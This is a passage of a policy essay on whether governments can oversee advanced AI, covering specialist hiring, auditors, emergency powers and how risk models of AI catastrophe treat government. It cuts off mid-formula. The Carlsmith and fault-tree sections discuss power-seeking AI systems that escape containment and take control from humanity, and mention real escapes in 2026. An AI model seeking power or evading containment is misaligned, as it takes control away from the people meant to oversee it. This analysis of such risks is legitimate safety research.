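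Another reader asked why companies chasing next quarter's profit would do any better. Tabarrok replied that owners care about the future because it affects the price they can sell at. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But this incentive covers only losses the owners bear. The shareholders of a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion. If its model has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $5 billion. Other people bear at least $95 billion of the expected damage, so somebody has to make the company account for it.

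Rules can also exempt small companies. California's failed SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act were both drafted to cover only companies spending over $100 million on training runs (Lawfare, 2025). Stopping development altogether is another way to ask less of officials. A reader of *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a summary of an economist's objections, favours an international pause because it requires less technical competence than detailed rules. A pause would be simpler to write, but to enforce it governments would have to detect secret training runs in other countries, which may be harder than reading a company's safety plan.

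Events since 2024 have only partly supported Tabarrok's argument. Tabarrok wrote that no government would consider rules about AI systems acting against human interests, but the EU now requires providers of the most advanced models to address the risk of losing control. The prediction about rivalry has held up better, since President Trump said that the Super Intelligence Force was meant to keep America in the lead. I think the public-choice case is a good reason to prefer narrow rules that are easy to check, but not to keep governments ignorant, because the politicians Tabarrok describes will intervene anyway once AI affects their armies or their voters' jobs.

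### Capacity, aims and accountability

People in this argument often confuse what a government can do with what it wants to do and who can stop it. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* similarly distinguishes capable institutions from wise ones, which use good judgement when they are uncertain. The table sorts governments by their capacity to oversee AI and by whether outsiders can correct their aims.

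| | Voters, courts and the press can correct the government | They mostly can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher capacity** | Britain, which has a large testing institute and a parliament that questions ministers about its warnings | China, whose regulators can act within days but often hear bad news late |
| **Lower capacity** | Germany before it set up its own AI testing body | Myanmar since the 2021 coup, whose generals don't control much of the country |

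These placements are rough. Britain can test a model well but has few powers to stop one. Germany has long had capable ministries and courts, but its National Security Council did not decide to create an AI Security Institute until 8 June 2026, according to the legal research institute LawAI (2026).

Accountability doesn't guarantee good aims. Voters may want their country to win an AI race, and a government that answers to them may cut safety tests to help it win. An unaccountable ruler may be very careful about some dangers because he doesn't want to lose power to an AI system.

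So the effect of more capacity depends on the danger. Almost any government would want to stop an AI system that had escaped human control, or a terrorist using AI to make a virus, and a more capable government has a better chance of doing so. But if the investment that builds this capacity also speeds up the development of such AI systems, it adds to the danger too. For concentration of power, more capacity helps in the left-hand column, where courts can use it to restrain a company or a minister, but probably makes the problem worse in the right-hand column. A risk model that gives capacity a single effect on "AI risk" would average these different effects.

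A democratic government can also turn authoritarian and keep the powers it already had. Germany's democratic constitution of 1919 let the president suspend civil liberties in an emergency. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, Hitler's government used that power to arrest its opponents. To such a government, a system that monitors everyone's use of AI would be far more useful than a laboratory that tests models and publishes the results, even if the system was built only to catch terrorists.

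## What could raise government capacity in time?

A government that wants to oversee AI better can hire experts on special terms, cut layers of procedure that slow its officials down, let private auditors check developers under government supervision, or pass emergency powers before it needs them. These reforms help at different stages of responding to a problem, and some would take long enough for developers to release several new generations of models.

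| Proposal | Steps it mainly helps | Likely time | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special hiring and pay | Notice, understand, correct | One to two years for a team | Britain built a large testing team quickly, but many US recruits were easy to dismiss | New leaders or better offers take the staff away |
| Fewer procedural layers | Decide, carry out | Weeks for an agency's own habits, years for laws | Mostly cases that practitioners describe | Officials drop a safeguard that mattered |
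| Supervised private auditors | Notice, understand | 2028 for the first compulsory US audits | An experiment with pollution auditors | Companies choose lenient auditors |
| Powers prepared in advance | Decide, have authority | Months or years to pass, days to use | Emergency authorisation of medicines | Officials use them badly, or never give them up |

### Hiring and keeping specialists

A government can recruit technical staff quickly, as Britain did. When Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce that became UK AISI in June 2023, its department employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. Two years later the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It paid them far more than most civil servants earn but much less than developers pay, so money can't have been the only attraction. The taskforce also started with £100 million and reported directly to the prime minister,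 its staff could test models before release, and many AI researchers already lived in London. A government that matched the salaries without these other advantages might recruit less successfully.

The United States tried a government-wide recruitment drive. After President Biden's AI order of October 2023, agencies could use "direct hire authority", which skips some usual steps for ranking applicants. They expected to hire about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and 500 more by September 2025. According to Brookings, about a third of federal job adverts that mentioned AI skills used a faster hiring route, compared with 17% of other technical adverts.

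Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, called the results middling in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024). One problem was that many agencies didn't know what they would use the specialists for. Governments have outsourced so much of their computing that some managers no longer know how their own systems work. In 2020 Pahlka worked with California's unemployment department, where none of the 5,000 or so employees understood how all its IT systems fitted together. Officials like these tend to ask a supplier what AI could do for them, and they end up signing a new contract instead of hiring a specialist.

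Ordinary hiring procedures can also reject excellent candidates. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a contest to find flaws in Pentagon software. The team that ran the contest wanted to hire him, but the personnel office didn't recognise the programming tools on his CV. It rejected him and suggested that he sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. Personnel staff usually screen applicants alone because they believe this prevents favouritism, but the law doesn't require it. Having specialists assess applicants costs little, and agencies that tried it in a federal pilot got better recruits.

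Keeping recruits proved harder than hiring them. Brookings couldn't establish how many of the AI recruits left in the mass dismissals of 2025. The government also abolished 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies, and turned the US Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk first led. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise, compared with 318 AI-related adverts in 2024 alone. A new programme, the US Tech Force, brings in technologists for two years. That is long enough to build a test of a model's hacking skills, but a team that replaces its members every two years would struggle to retest old fixes or notice slow changes.

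Governments can also train the staff they have. *Learning as infrastructure* (Ballesteros, 2025) cites Singapore's compulsory AI course for all public servants and a United Arab Emirates programme for chief AI officers, but gives no results for either. A good course might have helped Australian officials see sooner why OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach mattered, but it wouldn't have qualified them to test models.

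### Rules that harden on the way down

New specialists achieve little if they spend most of their time seeking approval. Pahlka argues that a sensible rule becomes more rigid at each level of a bureaucracy, and calls this the "cascade of rigidity". For example, under a US information-security law, agencies should choose the protections that suit each system from a menu of about 300. Pahlka reports that teams routinely have to install all of them.

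Suppose a team building a simple website decides that only 60 of the 300 protections are relevant. Managers at several levels have to sign, and most of them can't judge whether the team chose well. If hackers later get in, a manager who accepted 60 will have to explain the missing 240, while one who insisted on all 300 can say that the agency did everything possible. A compliance officer also gains nothing by allowing an exception. The team therefore installs everything, and spends months on irrelevant protections instead of looking for real weaknesses.

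AI rules can become rigid in the same way. When federal guidance on AI began to appear, one official told health researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics. Somebody eventually corrected the mistake. Older laws also cause delays. Federal agencies often need White House approval to survey the public, and getting it takes six to nine months, according to Brookings. An agency that wanted to ask several hundred water utilities whether they had repaired their software could request emergency clearance, but its staff would have to know that this option existed.

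Pahlka advises legislators to identify and remove whatever stops an agency from doing its job, rather than give it another order. Often the obstacle is that officials can't move money between projects. This is a particular problem for AI because federal budgeting starts about a year and a half before the spending year. The Technology Modernization Fund, which can fund projects more flexibly, awarded $10 million to the US AI Safety Institute, as much as the current annual budget of its successor, CAISI.

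The evidence for this approach is mostly individual cases. Pahlka compares a free tax-filing tool, which the tax agency built largely with government staff, to a new student-aid form, for which the Education Department relied on rigid contracts. In a survey, 90% of the tax tool's users rated it excellent or above average, while the Education Department lost track of 70,000 emails containing documents from applicants' parents. The contrast fits the theory, but Pahlka chose both cases, and the tax agency also had a new head who cared about delivery. The upheaval of 2025 then halted the tax project.

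Later data fit less well with Pahlka's expectation that safeguards would work as barricades. In 2025 agencies had to describe how they tested and monitored any "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that forms the main basis of an important decision. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information. If safeguards had worked as barricades, agencies would have held these systems back, but many seem to have deployed them with incomplete forms. A missing description doesn't prove that a safeguard was missing, but the rule may delay careful teams far more than careless ones.

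DOGE shows the risk of removing obstacles too quickly. Its staff sought access to sensitive data across the government, and several courts found that the staff couldn't show a legitimate need for the private information they had obtained. Brookings thinks the episode may have made agencies more reluctant to share data. A safer way to cut layers of approval would be to let one qualified person approve a team's choice of protections and record the reasons.

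### Private auditors under public supervision

A government that can't hire enough testers could let private specialists examine developers, license those specialists, and remove bad ones. The two closest state laws each contain half of this scheme. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't license auditors, while California will approve auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one.

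The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even the larger fine is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors compare each company with its own published safety plan, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that the law relies on a profession that does not yet exist.

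California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes using these organizations voluntary. The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version gave developers an incentive to have their models certified. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, which might have let a weak certificate protect a developer in court, but without it developers have less reason to pay for an audit.

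*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading AI companies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act would require audits by organisations that the government licenses and oversees.

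Both state laws forbid developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much this can matter. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

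Illinois could copy the random assignment and the common fund fairly easily, but repeating the measurements would be harder. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and get a number that other engineers accept, but it remains "notoriously difficult" to build AI tests that measure what they should, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). So the state would still need some excellent testers of its own to check the private testers' work.

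It would also compete with other employers for these experts. A Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), recommends strengthening the state's network of evaluators. Three experts who contributed to the report have since changed jobs. One moved to the California office that receives AI incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.

### Powers kept in reserve

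An auditor can find a dangerous model but can't order it offline. Legislators could give officials that power now and keep it dormant until a defined emergency occurs. Winter and Bullock also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions without waiting for a new statute. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, sets a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, a number that can soon go out of date.

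Medicine offers a precedent. In 2004 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broader power to authorise unapproved medical products during an emergency. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its COVID-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it 21 days later, after reviewing a trial of more than 40,000 people. Full approval took until August 2021. The FDA already had the legal power and staff who could read trial data, so officials could concentrate on the decision.

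The same system failed twice earlier that year. In February, after the health secretary declared an emergency, hospital laboratories needed FDA authorisation for coronavirus tests they had developed themselves. This slowed testing until the agency relaxed the requirement at the end of the month. In March, on thin evidence, the agency authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted. It withdrew the authorisation in June. An emergency power over AI could fail in similar ways if a minister used it to clear a favoured company's model, or if an order stopped independent researchers from testing the model that caused the emergency.

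Any such power needs a rule for when it can be used. The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" one, which leaves officials to judge what is impending. A minister could wait too long out of timidity or act on a rumour out of ambition. Emergency powers also tend to outlast their purpose. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. A power to take AI models offline could lapse after 30 days unless the legislature voted to extend it, which would leave time to contain a dangerous system without giving the government a permanent means of punishing companies it dislikes.

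### Should governments use more AI themselves?

Officials might also get more done by using AI. *The AI Adoption Gap*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly, but that rushing would be dangerous.

Agencies may need to adopt AI quickly to keep up with their workload. If companies use AI to produce software, legal filings and lobbying letters faster, agencies will have more to check and will need similar tools. They may also need AI to test other AI systems or to supervise thousands of AI agents at once. Forethought expects the gap between government and industry to widen. Suppose the best systems become twice as capable every year and an agency always uses tools that are two years old. Its tools will always be a quarter as capable as the best, but the absolute difference will double every year.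 That difference could matter a great deal when the agency is trying to catch an intruder who uses the newest model, though it hardly matters for sorting post.

A government that waits may then adopt AI in a panic after some conspicuous failure, when it has little time for testing, few experienced staff and perhaps only one or two suppliers to choose from. Forethought wants people to prepare for two bad scenarios:

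- In a collapse of state capacity, the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective.
- In a rushed adoption, a crisis or a sudden change of priorities leads the government to hand important work to AI systems that it hasn't tested properly.

To avoid both, *The AI Adoption Gap* recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying the purchase of AI and repairing government data systems. It also proposes strict testing where mistakes would be most serious, and backup staff who could take over if a system failed. To prepare for a collapse, it suggests building up independent auditors and institutions in other countries that could do some of the US government's work. To prepare for a rushed adoption, it suggests pretested tools and teams of outside experts who could join agencies at short notice.

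Outside help also has to get through the government's procedures, which is the weak point of this insurance. A ready-made monitoring tool still needs security approval, a contract and trained users, all of which are best arranged before an emergency. Standby experts would be more useful if they already had security clearances and had practised with the agency they would join.

Adopting AI early has its own dangers. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could read sensitive data or influence decisions, and military systems could escalate a conflict. Rival countries may also speed up their own programmes in response. The paper argues for accepting these risks because governments will probably adopt AI more slowly than would be safest.

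### What the adoption figures show

Brookings counted more than 3,600 federal uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the total. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, medium-sized ones 48 and small ones 5. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported status were still pilots or had not yet started.

The count fits Forethought's picture of uneven adoption better than its picture of a government falling behind, but it isn't a good test of either. Some of the growth came from clearer reporting instructions, and some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI. The figures also leave out the Pentagon, which accounts for most federal spending on AI contracts. Nearly half of the uses at Veterans Affairs support health and medical services, and more than half of those at the Justice Department support law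 enforcement. Reading scans faster may improve a hospital, but it doesn't help CAISI test AI models.

Measurements of officials' work would be more informative than counts. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft Copilot and reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. In a separate evaluation at about the same time, the Department for Business and Trade found that its staff wrote and summarised documents faster, but it found no solid evidence that they were more productive overall. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and they may not use the saved time productively. The models in both trials are now badly out of date, so current ones may help more, but neither trial tested the kind of work that a safety regulator does.

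### Advice from the companies' own models

AI could probably help ministers more by improving a few big decisions than by drafting thousands of letters. An official could ask an AI assistant for quick forecasts, or have it compare a developer's 200-page safety report with last year's and list what the company has left out.

But the assistant may come from a company that the government oversees. Suppose an official asks an OpenAI model whether OpenAI's account of an incident is complete. Even if nobody at OpenAI intended to bias the answer, the model may have learned the company's view of what counts as an incident, and the official may not notice. *The AI Adoption Gap* cites research on policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. That research found that staff often could not do this.

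Governments can also become dependent on a supplier because switching is difficult. Microsoft supplies about 85% of the US government's office software, and agencies have found it hard to leave even though Chinese government hackers have repeatedly broken into its systems. Contractors were already involved in 72% of the federal AI systems in full use whose developers Brookings could identify. Competition helps for now, since the Pentagon could still work with rivals such as xAI when it fell out with Anthropic and declared it a "supply chain risk". If only one company could supply a good enough model, a regulator might hesitate to order that model offline because it would lose its own AI assistants too.

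An agency can limit this dependence by using models from at least two companies and by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Officials can test the models better by giving each one old cases in which they know what went wrong, including some in which its developer was at fault, and scoring the answers. The Medicare breach would be a good first case for OpenAI's models, but officials would also need unpublished cases, because a model's training data may include accounts of the breach.

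## Where does government appear in models of AI catastrophe?

Government action, such as hiring model testers or passing emergency powers, makes an AI catastrophe less likely only if it interrupts one of the steps leading to it. Risk models set out those steps, but some leave government out, some hold its performance fixed at about its usual level, and others let users vary it to see how the risk changes. Some models do more than one of these because they handle prevention differently from the response to a system that is already dangerous.

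### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the best-known attempts to quantify the risk of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns highly capable systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. It has six premises, and the probability given to each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

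| Premise | Probability | Government action in Carlsmith's explanation of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | None |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | None |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Regulation and liability make doubtful systems less attractive |
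| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Regulation, responses to earlier incidents, and weak international coordination |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | The world may get "its act together" in time |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his central estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are now mostly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, but later writers on AI risk still cite the argument.

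Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice an AI system seeking power and stop it. A laboratory might shut down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet. After a bigger failure, governments might pass new laws, sign treaties or ban some automated systems. Carlsmith thinks this could be enough to avert catastrophe, and points out that societies have held back from human cloning. Climate change is a discouraging comparison, because the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s but the problem was still getting worse in 2021.

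Carlsmith takes government seriously but does not give correction its own premise. The 40% for premise 5 combines judgements about how powerful the AI systems would be and how well people would respond. Two readers might both accept that number, one because the systems seem beatable but governments seem incompetent, and the other because governments seem competent but the systems seem very powerful. These readers would disagree about whether better government would help.

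Premise 4 also depends on how people respond to warning shots. Carlsmith expects several, and the premise comes true only if the response is inadequate. The escapes of summer 2026 are the kind of warning Carlsmith had in mind, and they led to no new federal duty for American developers. A government could also make the first two premises less likely to come true, for example by limiting the computing power available for training, or more likely, for example by buying such systems for its army.

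### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the events that would have to combine to cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study nuclear power stations. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Catastrophe requires all of these conditions:

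- Such self-improvement is possible.
- People create a system that can start it.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- The system doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

A government that reliably blocked any one of the steps required for this kind of catastrophe would prevent it. Barrett and Baum model interventions as decisions, so policy can vary, and they list governments among the bodies that could act. A review board could forbid a risky project or move its funding to a safer one, which might stop people from creating the system. Barrett and Baum note that a board could fail because it misjudges the research, has no authority over projects abroad, or never hears about a secret one. Governments could also pay for research on safe goals.

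Government has no role in the containment part of Barrett and Baum's model. This part includes limits built into the AI system's own hardware or software, and other AI systems that keep it in check. In a footnote, they say they leave out containment by the rest of society. The tree therefore doesn't cover officials who find an escaped AI system on rented computers and order the cloud company to switch those computers off. It also has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that rigorous estimates would need much more research.

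### Chin's paths from hazard to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers a wider range of dangers, most of which don't require superintelligence. Each has a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence.

| Danger | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where people could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model that can help make them | Somebody releases a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death | Limit the model's abilities, or make a pandemic less likely or less severe |
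| Cyberattack | A model with hacking skills | An attack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, or more conflict | Limit the model's abilities, strengthen defences, or contain the damage |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI system | It makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Mainly halt development in time |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | They displace human workers | People lose their autonomy | Manage how society adopts AI, and meet people's needs |
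| Environmental harm | Energy-hungry data centres | More use of carbon-heavy energy | Environmental damage | Use less energy, supply cleaner energy, or remove carbon |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between countries | Almost any trigger | War | Manage relations between countries |

Government intervention appears as one of the measures that could interrupt the chain of hazards, events and consequences, not as a step in the chain. In the biological case, health agencies would do much of the work of limiting a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, Chin expects that most of the effort would have to come after companies release capable AI, because people want its benefits. Tax and welfare systems would need to make sure that people without jobs can still afford to live.

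Governments come closest to being part of the chain of events that leads to catastrophe when they cause the danger. In the geopolitical case, countries race to develop AI before their rivals do, and the tension between them leads to war.

Chin's historical comparison for environmental harm does include a step where governments act. In 1974 scientists proposed that chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners might destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals out, and the agreement took effect in 1989. A chain that ran only from refrigerators to ozone loss to skin cancer would have left out this agreement, which changed the result. But Chin drew the chains to help people find places to intervene, not to estimate how likely each disaster is, and warns that each chain shows only one possible scenario.

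### The gap between capability and control

In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put governments inside the model itself. They define a gap that can change over time:

gap = what AI systems can do − people's capacity to control them

Control capacity is the combined ability of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, limit and interrupt what AI systems do. If AI stayed the same, a government would narrow the gap by hiring good testers or passing a usable emergency law. The two sides of the gap have no common scale, so the formula can help organise questions but can't measure the gap. The gap can widen and still leave a margin of safety, or it may already be dangerous even if it stays the same.

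Timing matters as well as size. Suppose a developer adds an important new ability every two months, and officials need six months to assess one and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this delay need not cause harm, because existing limits may already cover the new ability or the developer may wait for officials.

Models of AI catastrophe describe four routes: an AI system that acts against its designers' intentions, people who misuse AI, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes companies to deploy unsafe systems. Different factors matter for different routes. For example, an AI system's autonomy matters when it acts by itself, but a criminal can do great harm with a system that only follows instructions. Weak safeguards and governance are a factor in all four. Governance can fail through delay, divided responsibility, poor information or weak enforcement even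 while every institution is still working.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate a catastrophe from what follows it:

existential risk = (chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent loss) + chance of a permanent loss without such a catastrophe

A permanent loss means human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, or a lasting end to people's influence over their future. Governments can affect all three outcomes by preventing the catastrophe, organising the recovery, and keeping the power to take back decisions that people have gradually handed to AI. Recovery may depend more on whether anyone can direct it than on what survives, because a society could keep its engineers and equipment but be unable to get them where they are needed.

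The model's weakness is that it counts governments and companies together. A careful developer in a country with no AI law could have the same control capacity as a careless one under a strict regulator, even though the first country needs a law and the second needs a better developer. Sienicki and Sienicki partly address this by recommending separate requirements for each kind of failure, since a good total can hide one critical weakness. But they give no probabilities and no way to work out how much a better regulator would reduce the risk.

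### Models that put institutions at the centre

Some researchers start from society's defences instead of the AI system. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence against any threat to humanity. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover. For a pandemic, these might be laboratory safety rules, quarantines, and food stores in remote places. Humanity goes extinct only if all three layers fail, so halving the chance that any one layer fails halves the risk of extinction.

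For AI, prevention could mean a testing body blocking a dangerous release, and response could mean an order to a cloud company. Resilience could mean water and food supplies that work without computer networks, though these would help much less against an AI system hunting for survivors. Three of Barrett and Baum's five interventions (review boards, safety research and limits built into the system) are clearly prevention. Carlsmith's fifth premise combines much of response and resilience into one number.

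These defences can weaken, and AI may be one of the causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's concept of a risk factor. This is a situation that might not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a disaster more likely or makes people less able to respond. The usual example is war between great powers, which could lead countries to build and use worse weapons.

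Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the AI of 2022 could already be a risk factor, because it was changing who holds power. Rivalry over AI discourages countries from cooperating and diverts resources from other dangers. Surveillance systems give governments more power over their citizens. Technology companies can also resist governments more easily. In February 2021 Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the dispute ended in an agreement. This dispute is better evidence of companies' power than the paper's comparison of Alphabet's yearly revenue of $183 billion with the GDP of countries, because revenue and GDP measure different things and a company can't pass laws.

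In this account, a government could change the outcome by protecting its ability to act before any AI system gets out of control, which would also help against nuclear war and pandemics. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set out to show that harmful paths exist, and they deliberately say little about how AI could help governments respond, so their paper can't show whether AI makes governments weaker overall.

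Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, treats the weakening of institutions as part of one type of catastrophe. A "decisive" catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust until a fairly modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. For example, if years of fake videos and automated fraud had taught people to ignore official messages, a cyberattack on banks that would be manageable today might start a panic that the government couldn't calm.

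Governments have their best chance to change this outcome long before the emergency. Ordinary work against fraud, disinformation and discrimination therefore helps prevent catastrophe, although many people treat those harms as a separate subject. Chin defines gradual loss of control in similar terms, but the chain from capable AI to displaced workers to lost autonomy does not include weakening institutions.

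The main difficulty is knowing when the damage has become dangerous. Kasirzadeh suggests how researchers might look for a critical threshold, for example by studying past trends and consulting experts, but doesn't set one. Without a threshold, it is hard to tell an approaching collapse from trouble that societies usually get through.

| Model | Government's role in prevention | Government's role in the response |
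|---|---|---|
| Chin | Outside the chain, except when rivalry causes the danger | Outside the chain |
| Carlsmith | Fixed background | Fixed background |
| Barrett and Baum | Varies | Mostly absent |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Varies, together with developers' safeguards | Varies, together with developers' safeguards |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Varies | Varies |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Varies as AI shifts power | Varies as AI shifts power |
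| Kasirzadeh | Varies as small harms build up | Varies as small harms build up |

Carlsmith's model is the only one that assigns probabilities to an AI catastrophe, and the only one that holds government fixed. The models that cover institutions in the most detail include no numbers for them.

### What 22 experts listed as unsolved

More recently, researchers have tried to quantify AI risks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) combined the results of a workshop of 22 experts with their own analysis. They focused on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. They compared two methods.

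One method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, breaks a scenario into how often people attempt an attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm follows. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each part. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can include defences as well as attacks, so it could in principle include a government's response.

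The unsolved problems fall into five groups:

- **Structure:** which kind of diagram suits which danger, and how to represent factors that influence one another.
- **Scope:** how many scenarios to include, and in how much detail. A model that covers only some of the possible disasters will probably underestimate the total risk.
- **Evidence:** how to turn test results into probabilities, and whether general forecasters or AI models can stand in for scarce experts.
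- **Checking and updating:** how to validate a model of events that have never happened, and when to revise it.
- **Governance:** who should build risk models, who should check them, and who should see the details.

The list does not include government crisis response as a separate problem. The closest item is a criticism of how risk models are structured. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models describe one likely attack against an assumed defence, so these models treat the government's actions as fixed. In a real attack, defenders adapt and attackers change tactics in reply, sometimes within hours.

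The experts know how to add a government step to these models, but doing so takes a lot of work. A model with five factors has ten pairs of factors that might influence each other, and one with ten factors has 45. A realistic government step would add several factors, such as whether officials notice the attack, agree on what to do and have the legal power to do it. A standard Bayesian network also can't represent feedback loops, such as when a shutdown order changes the attacker's behaviour in a way that requires another order. Researchers could instead simulate attackers and defenders who react to each other, or keep the model simple and replace it often. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

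Nuclear engineers dealt with a simpler version of this problem decades ago. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues name as an inspiration, used event trees. An event tree starts from an accident, such as a loss of cooling water, and branches according to whether each safety system and operator action succeeds. An AI version could branch on whether officials find the rented computers and whether the cloud company obeys the officials. But reactor engineers knew their machines' parts and could list most of the ways they might fail, and nobody has a comparably complete list for a general-purpose AI system.

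Governments appear in the discussion of governance mainly as users and organisers of risk models. Some participants wanted developers to produce the first version of each model and outsiders to challenge it. They agreed that an organisation shouldn't both advise and audit the same company, and suggested that governments might coordinate incident reporting. Some liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models, though they noted that governments have pressed the panel to be cautious about the risks.

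Modellers could draw a first rough estimate of government response from crisis planning. For their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues judged whether a generally competent government could improvise particular actions in time. Judgements like these could become branches of an event tree.

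## When does leaving government out make a risk model wrong?

An insurance company can forecast a town's fire losses well without mentioning the fire brigade, as long as the brigade stays about the same, because the company's records of past fires already reflect the brigade's work. But the town council can't use that forecast to decide whether to close the fire station, because it doesn't show how many houses would burn without one. Leaving out the brigade can also make the company underestimate the chance of a large fire. If the company multiplies the average chance that a fire reaches a second house by the average chance that it then reaches a third, the result will be too low when the brigade is slower on some nights than others, because a slow brigade makes both more likely.

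A model of AI catastrophe that leaves government out, or holds it fixed, can go wrong in the same ways. Three questions show whether it does:

1. **Does the government's response change the outcome?** If it doesn't, leaving it out is harmless.
2. **Does the response differ between cases, or could somebody change it?** If so, a model without it can't show what better government would be worth.
3. **Is the response linked to other steps in the model?** If so, even the total risk may be wrong.

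### Splitting the risk in two

Let C be a catastrophe, G a competent government response, and q the probability of that response. Then:

P(C) = q × P(C | G) + (1 − q) × P(C | not G)

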